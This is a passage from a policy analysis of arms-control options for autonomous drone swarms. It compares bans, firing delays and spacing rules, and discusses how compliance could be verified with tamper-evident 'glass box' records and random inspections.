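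That last objection applies even more strongly to their own proposal, because a country that will not keep its swarms away from a rival's is unlikely to give up swarms altogether. They might answer that a simple prohibition attracts more support than complicated rules and, unlike them, creates a stigma. The count of 98 states shows that support for binding rules is broad. But a flash war needs two automatic forces, and the countries best able to build them include the two that blocked the negotiations.

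The table shows whether each of the main options would slow an exchange between two drone swarms 300 m apart, where each round of replies takes two seconds.

| Measure | If both sides observe it | If only one side does |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | A person approves each reply, adding anything from one second to a minute | The other side still replies at machine speed |
| 30-second wait before return fire | Each round takes 32 seconds | Two replies take 34 seconds, but a real attacker gains time |
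| Swarms stay 3 km apart | Each round takes 11 seconds | The other side can close the gap |
| Ten automatic return shots per swarm | Rounds are just as fast, but replies end after 20 | Replies end soon after that side stops |
| No radar locks outside combat | Fewer false alarms, same speed | Still fewer false alarms |
| Hotline | No effect in the first minute | Does not work |
| Rules protecting civilians | No effect over an empty sea | No effect over an empty sea |

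The effect of a ban on weapons that fire without human control depends on how it defines that control. The ban does little if operators approve everything within a second, because each round of an exchange then takes three seconds instead of two. A treaty that required enough time for a real check would slow the exchange far more, though it would have to exempt last-resort guns such as the Phalanx, which leave no time for one. These exemptions would add little risk of escalation, since intercepting a missile does not normally provoke a reply.

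The wait and the cap address the danger most directly, and both can leave interception fully automatic. Neither requires a government to give up autonomous weapons, so they should be easier to accept than a ban. But a cap on return fire does not stop twenty drones from firing by mistake at the same glint of sunlight, and a force that wants to attack will ignore both limits.

The hotline fails this test but is still worth having. In most of the incidents since 2018, leaders had hours or weeks to decide how to respond, and a telephone call helps during that time.

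### What inspectors could see

Limits on autonomy may be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and may differ only in whether an operator has ticked a box on a screen. Few states would let a rival read their weapons' software, and one that did could change it back within minutes after the inspectors left.

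This is the strongest argument against any agreement on automatic modes, but a secret switch would be less useful than it seems. A force that never practises with its drones in automatic mode won't know how well they work in that mode, and large exercises are hard to hide. A cheater could practise in simulators, or in small groups indoors, but would then have to rely on that limited practice in its first real battle.

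Each side can check whether the other follows some rules without seeing its software. A ship's radar can measure whether a swarm stays 3 km away, and a receiver can detect a radar lock. The 1972 agreement also relied on behavior that each side could observe. But a rival would find out whether the other side had programmed a 30-second wait only after somebody fired.

Altmann and Sauer propose checking compliance afterwards for rules that depend on who made a decision. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box" that records its sensor data and the commands passed between the weapon and its operators. If another state suspected an illegal attack, it could ask the owner to hand the encrypted records to an international monitoring organisation.

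The owner must not be able to rewrite the records before handing them over, and Altmann and Sauer suggest that a tamper-resistant database such as a blockchain could help. The basic technique is fairly simple:

1. The box stores each event with its time, such as "target detected" or "operator approved".
2. It calculates a short digital fingerprint from that event and the previous fingerprint, so changing one old event changes every fingerprint after it.
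3. The owner regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the monitoring organisation, which cannot work out the events from it.
4. After a disputed shot, the organisation recalculates the fingerprints from the full record and compares them with those it already holds.

A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the owner sent the fingerprint. If the box itself is sound, investigators can see whether an approval came before the shot, what the sensors reported and how long the operator took. Approvals that always arrive a tenth of a second after the request almost certainly come from software, because people need longer than that to react even to a simple signal.

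A match does not show that the record was true when the box made it. A program could send the approval and add a random delay to imitate a person, or a real operator might have pressed the button without looking. The box also cannot prove what the owner's other weapons were doing, and it may not survive, because many attack drones destroy themselves when they strike. They could transmit their records first, but jamming might prevent that, and a drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia has no radio link.

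Random checks would catch some cheating. If 5 percent of a country's 1,000 declared drones had a missing or broken box, inspectors who examined 60 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these. The inspection would not find 50 undeclared drones kept in a warehouse.

It may not even be clear which machines need a box. The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target with lethal results. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the sensor that finds the target may change from one day to the next, so it isn't always possible to say in advance which parts form the weapon. A box on the launcher would record that an order arrived, but it might not record whether a person or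 a program elsewhere in the network had chosen the target.

Glass boxes may be more useful for proving an accident than for enforcing a ban. In the earlier example of an error-prone weapon whose owner might attack deliberately and blame a malfunction, a rival put the chance of an accident at 67 percent. Suppose an accident would leave a convincing record 90 percent of the time, and a deliberate attacker could fake one 20 percent of the time. A convincing record would then raise the rival's estimate to 90 percent. In a severe crisis, where the rival's estimate started at 17 percent, the same record would raise it only to about 47 percent.

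The owner would have to release the record within hours to influence the response, and releasing it would reveal how well the weapon's sensors work. Both sides would also have to choose the monitoring organisation and start sending it fingerprints before any crisis, because a record that first appears after the shot proves very little.
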